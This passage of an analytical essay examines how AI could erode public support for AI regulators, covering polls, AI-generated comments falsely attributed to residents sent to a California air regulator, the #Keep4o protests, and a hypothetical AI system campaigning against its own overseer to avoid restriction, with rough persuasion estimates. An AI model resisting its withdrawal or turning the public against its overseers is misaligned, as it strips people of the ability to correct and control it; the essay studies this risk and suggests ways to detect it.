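However, these questions measure whether people want regulation, not whether they support an actual overseer. This is closer to asking whether a country should have courts than whether it should obey a particular judge. People agreed much less on who should regulate. When Navigator Research asked them to pick the three entities they trusted most, 48 percent chose independent experts and 33 percent chose a new federal agency. AI companies and an international organisation got 21 percent each, and 17 percent trusted none of the options. Labow reports that 39 percent of adults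 trusted neither party to handle AI well.

The polls also leave out most of the drawbacks of regulation. People who favour safety standards in general might object if a regulator took away a product they used every day. The two polls on El Salvador's highest court differed in a similar way, because one was about a principle and the other was about a decision by a popular president. A company could try a form of court-baiting by releasing a popular but probably illegal product and blaming the regulator that blocked it.

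### AI-generated comments to an air regulator

AI could weaken oversight in at least three ways. A company or politician could use it against a regulator, users could defend a product that an overseer restricts, or an AI system could argue on its own behalf. The clearest known example of the first involves an air pollution regulator.

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in southern California, considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. Its board received more than 20,000 comments against them. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found that the company CiviClick had generated the comments with its AI-powered platform. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, according to Canary Media. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

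CleanTechnica (2026) reports that when the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the regulator or did not know about the message. That does not show how many of the 20,000 comments lacked a real person's consent. Planning Magazine says the emails swayed the decision, but the Los Angeles Times says only that they may have. Board members could have had other reasons to vote no, though two changed votes would have reversed the result.

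This campaign could work without changing public opinion, because it only had to make officials believe that many people objected. Its 20,000 messages amount to about one for every 850 residents. High support for regulation in polls therefore gives limited protection against this kind of attack. A regulator can defend itself by checking who sent the comments and by commissioning its own poll.

No similar case involving an AI regulator seems to be public. The industry spent money in the 2026 elections to campaign against supporters of regulation, but that is not an example of persuasion *by* AI.

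### The protests over GPT-4o

A popular AI product can also gain defenders when someone restricts it. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the change. About 27 percent expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as by calling it a companion, and 13 percent said they depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts complaining about the loss of model choice were more likely to mention users' rights. Lai argues that OpenAI turned private disappointment into collective protest by taking the choice away.

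*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the protest over a longer period, using 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts had received 58 million views by the time Wu collected them. In late January, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Posting peaked around February 13, but this time the company went ahead and retired the model that day. The protest may have helped keep GPT-4o available for the six months before then.

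Only 6,270 accounts wrote all those posts, an average of almost ten each. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a small, committed group may have influenced a large company. OpenAI could also have been responding to cancelled subscriptions or private complaints, which neither researcher could see.

GPT-4o's withdrawal was partly an ordinary product update, which no regulator had ordered, but it also involved safety. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, and one employee publicly called the older model "insufficiently aligned". In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. About 8 percent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about this kind of intervention. Users also had legitimate complaints, since some had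 paid for the model and built their work around it.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that once users become attached to a model, companies and regulators have less time to act before restrictions become too difficult to impose. Naito found that 58 of 74 Japanese posts and 29 of 76 English ones expressed attachment in the first 48 hours after the change. But people who were upset were more likely to post, so these figures do not show how common attachment was among users. The study also measured reactions to a company's decision, not willingness to accept regulation, so Naito's conclusion about regulators is plausible but untested.

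A government that restricts a chatbot doesn't lose subscribers, as a company might, but its legislators may hear from angry users, who are likely to care more than the majority who mildly favour regulation. The petition experiments suggest that AI could make this worse, because chatbots were especially good at getting people who already agreed with a cause to act.

### An AI system arguing on its own account

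The third possibility is that an AI system tries, without being asked, to turn the public against a body that oversees it. No such campaign appears to have been documented. That is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a small attempt could easily go unnoticed.

People decided to organise the GPT-4o protests, so the protests are not an example of AI weakening public backing for those who oversee it, though some protesters may have used AI to write their posts. (Naito removed posts that looked AI-generated, while Lai kept posts from automated accounts.) GPT-4o wrote its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5, but at OpenAI's request.

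The boundary is less clear when users defend a model because of its manner. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to actively oppose its withdrawal. This can happen even if the model has no plan or wish to survive. If developers train a model to please people, and people then fight to keep it, the overseer faces much the same opposition as if the model had asked for help.

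To identify a real case, investigators would need records showing that no user, developer or campaign had requested the message. Researchers could also test for a weaker version by asking a chatbot neutral questions about a proposed restriction on its own developer and an identical restriction on a rival, then comparing the answers. If the answers were consistently more hostile to the restriction on its own developer, they would favour that developer's interests, though the cause might be the chatbot's training data or the developer's instructions.

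### How far AI could move national opinion

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a persuasive chatbot could change the average opinion of an overseer:

change in average opinion = share of people reached × effect on each person × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose 5 percent of adults have a conversation with a chatbot that criticises a regulator. Suppose also that it moves them by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, as in the largest persuasion experiments, and that 40 percent of the effect remains a month later. The average falls by

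0.05 × 9.4 × 0.40 ≈ 0.19 points

The next table changes one of these three numbers at a time. The low and high values come from the experiments and polls already described.

| What changes | Low value | Fall in average opinion | High value | Fall in average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 1% | 0.04 | 21% | 0.79 |
| Effect on each person | 3.9 points | 0.08 | 12.9 points | 0.26 |
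| Share of the effect that lasts | 15% | 0.07 | 100% | 0.47 |

Reach affects the result most because it is the most uncertain number. Moving reach from the bottom of its range to the top makes the result 21 times as large, compared with about seven times for persistence and three times for effect size. The low value for reach is the response rate to the texts in Wisconsin's court election. The high value is the share of adults who told AP-NORC that they had used, or planned to use, AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that the main obstacle to AI persuasion may be getting people to engage with it.

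If all three numbers were at their highest, opinion would fall by 2.7 points. This assumes that the AI attacks the regulator in every one of those conversations, that opinions of regulators are as easy to change as opinions of policies, and that the effect never fades or people keep having new conversations. The real figure would probably be much lower.

A politician, by contrast, can reach almost everyone but sets off reactions that cancel out. In the earlier invented example of a president attacking a court, the national average fell by only 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that moved each person it talked to by 9.4 points would match that immediate effect by talking to about one adult in ten (0.9 / 9.4 ≈ 0.10). AI could therefore have a larger net effect than a politician's attack, but only if it reached far more people than campaign chatbots have so far.

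A campaign that wanted people to act would need fewer conversations. If each conversation raised the chance of signing a petition by 19.7 percentage points, as in the March 2026 experiment, it could collect 20,000 extra signatures with about 100,000 conversations (20,000 / 0.197). That would match the number of comments sent to the California air regulator, but the signatures would come from real people. At Wisconsin's response rate, the campaign would have to text about ten million people to have that many conversations.

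### Counter-campaigns, goodwill and distrust of AI

Defenders of an overseer can use the same tools. Chatbots have persuaded people in both political directions, and in 2026 the groups that favoured regulation or opposed the industry outspent those that wanted lighter rules. That could change by the next election, since Gage reports that Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Even with equal access to the technology, the two sides would not have equal reach, because a company with a popular chatbot already has an audience and a regulator would have to find one. Critics could also fairly object if a public agency used persuasive AI to protect its own powers.

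Overseers of AI have had little time to build the goodwill that has protected courts. In Marquette Law School's polls, approval of the US Supreme Court fell from 66 percent in September 2020 to 53 percent in May 2025, but 84 percent of adults in the May poll said a president must obey the Court's rulings. Few people can feel that kind of loyalty to an AI regulator that is new or does not exist yet. The evidence from courts may therefore understate how easily overseers of AI could lose public support.

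On the other hand, new oversight bodies are not yet identified with one party. That could change quickly if a president attacked one. Its average public rating might hardly change, but its support would depend on which party was in power.

People may also discount what AI says about its own regulation. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, though people can distrust a company's leaders and still believe its chatbot. In the persuasion experiments, warnings about bias or selective information reduced chatbots' influence, by about half in one case, but did not eliminate it.

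That distrust is probably weakest among the people a chatbot is most likely to reach. Navigator Research found that 40 percent of frequent AI users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11 percent of people who rarely or never used it. Even so, 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation, only slightly less than the share of the whole public.
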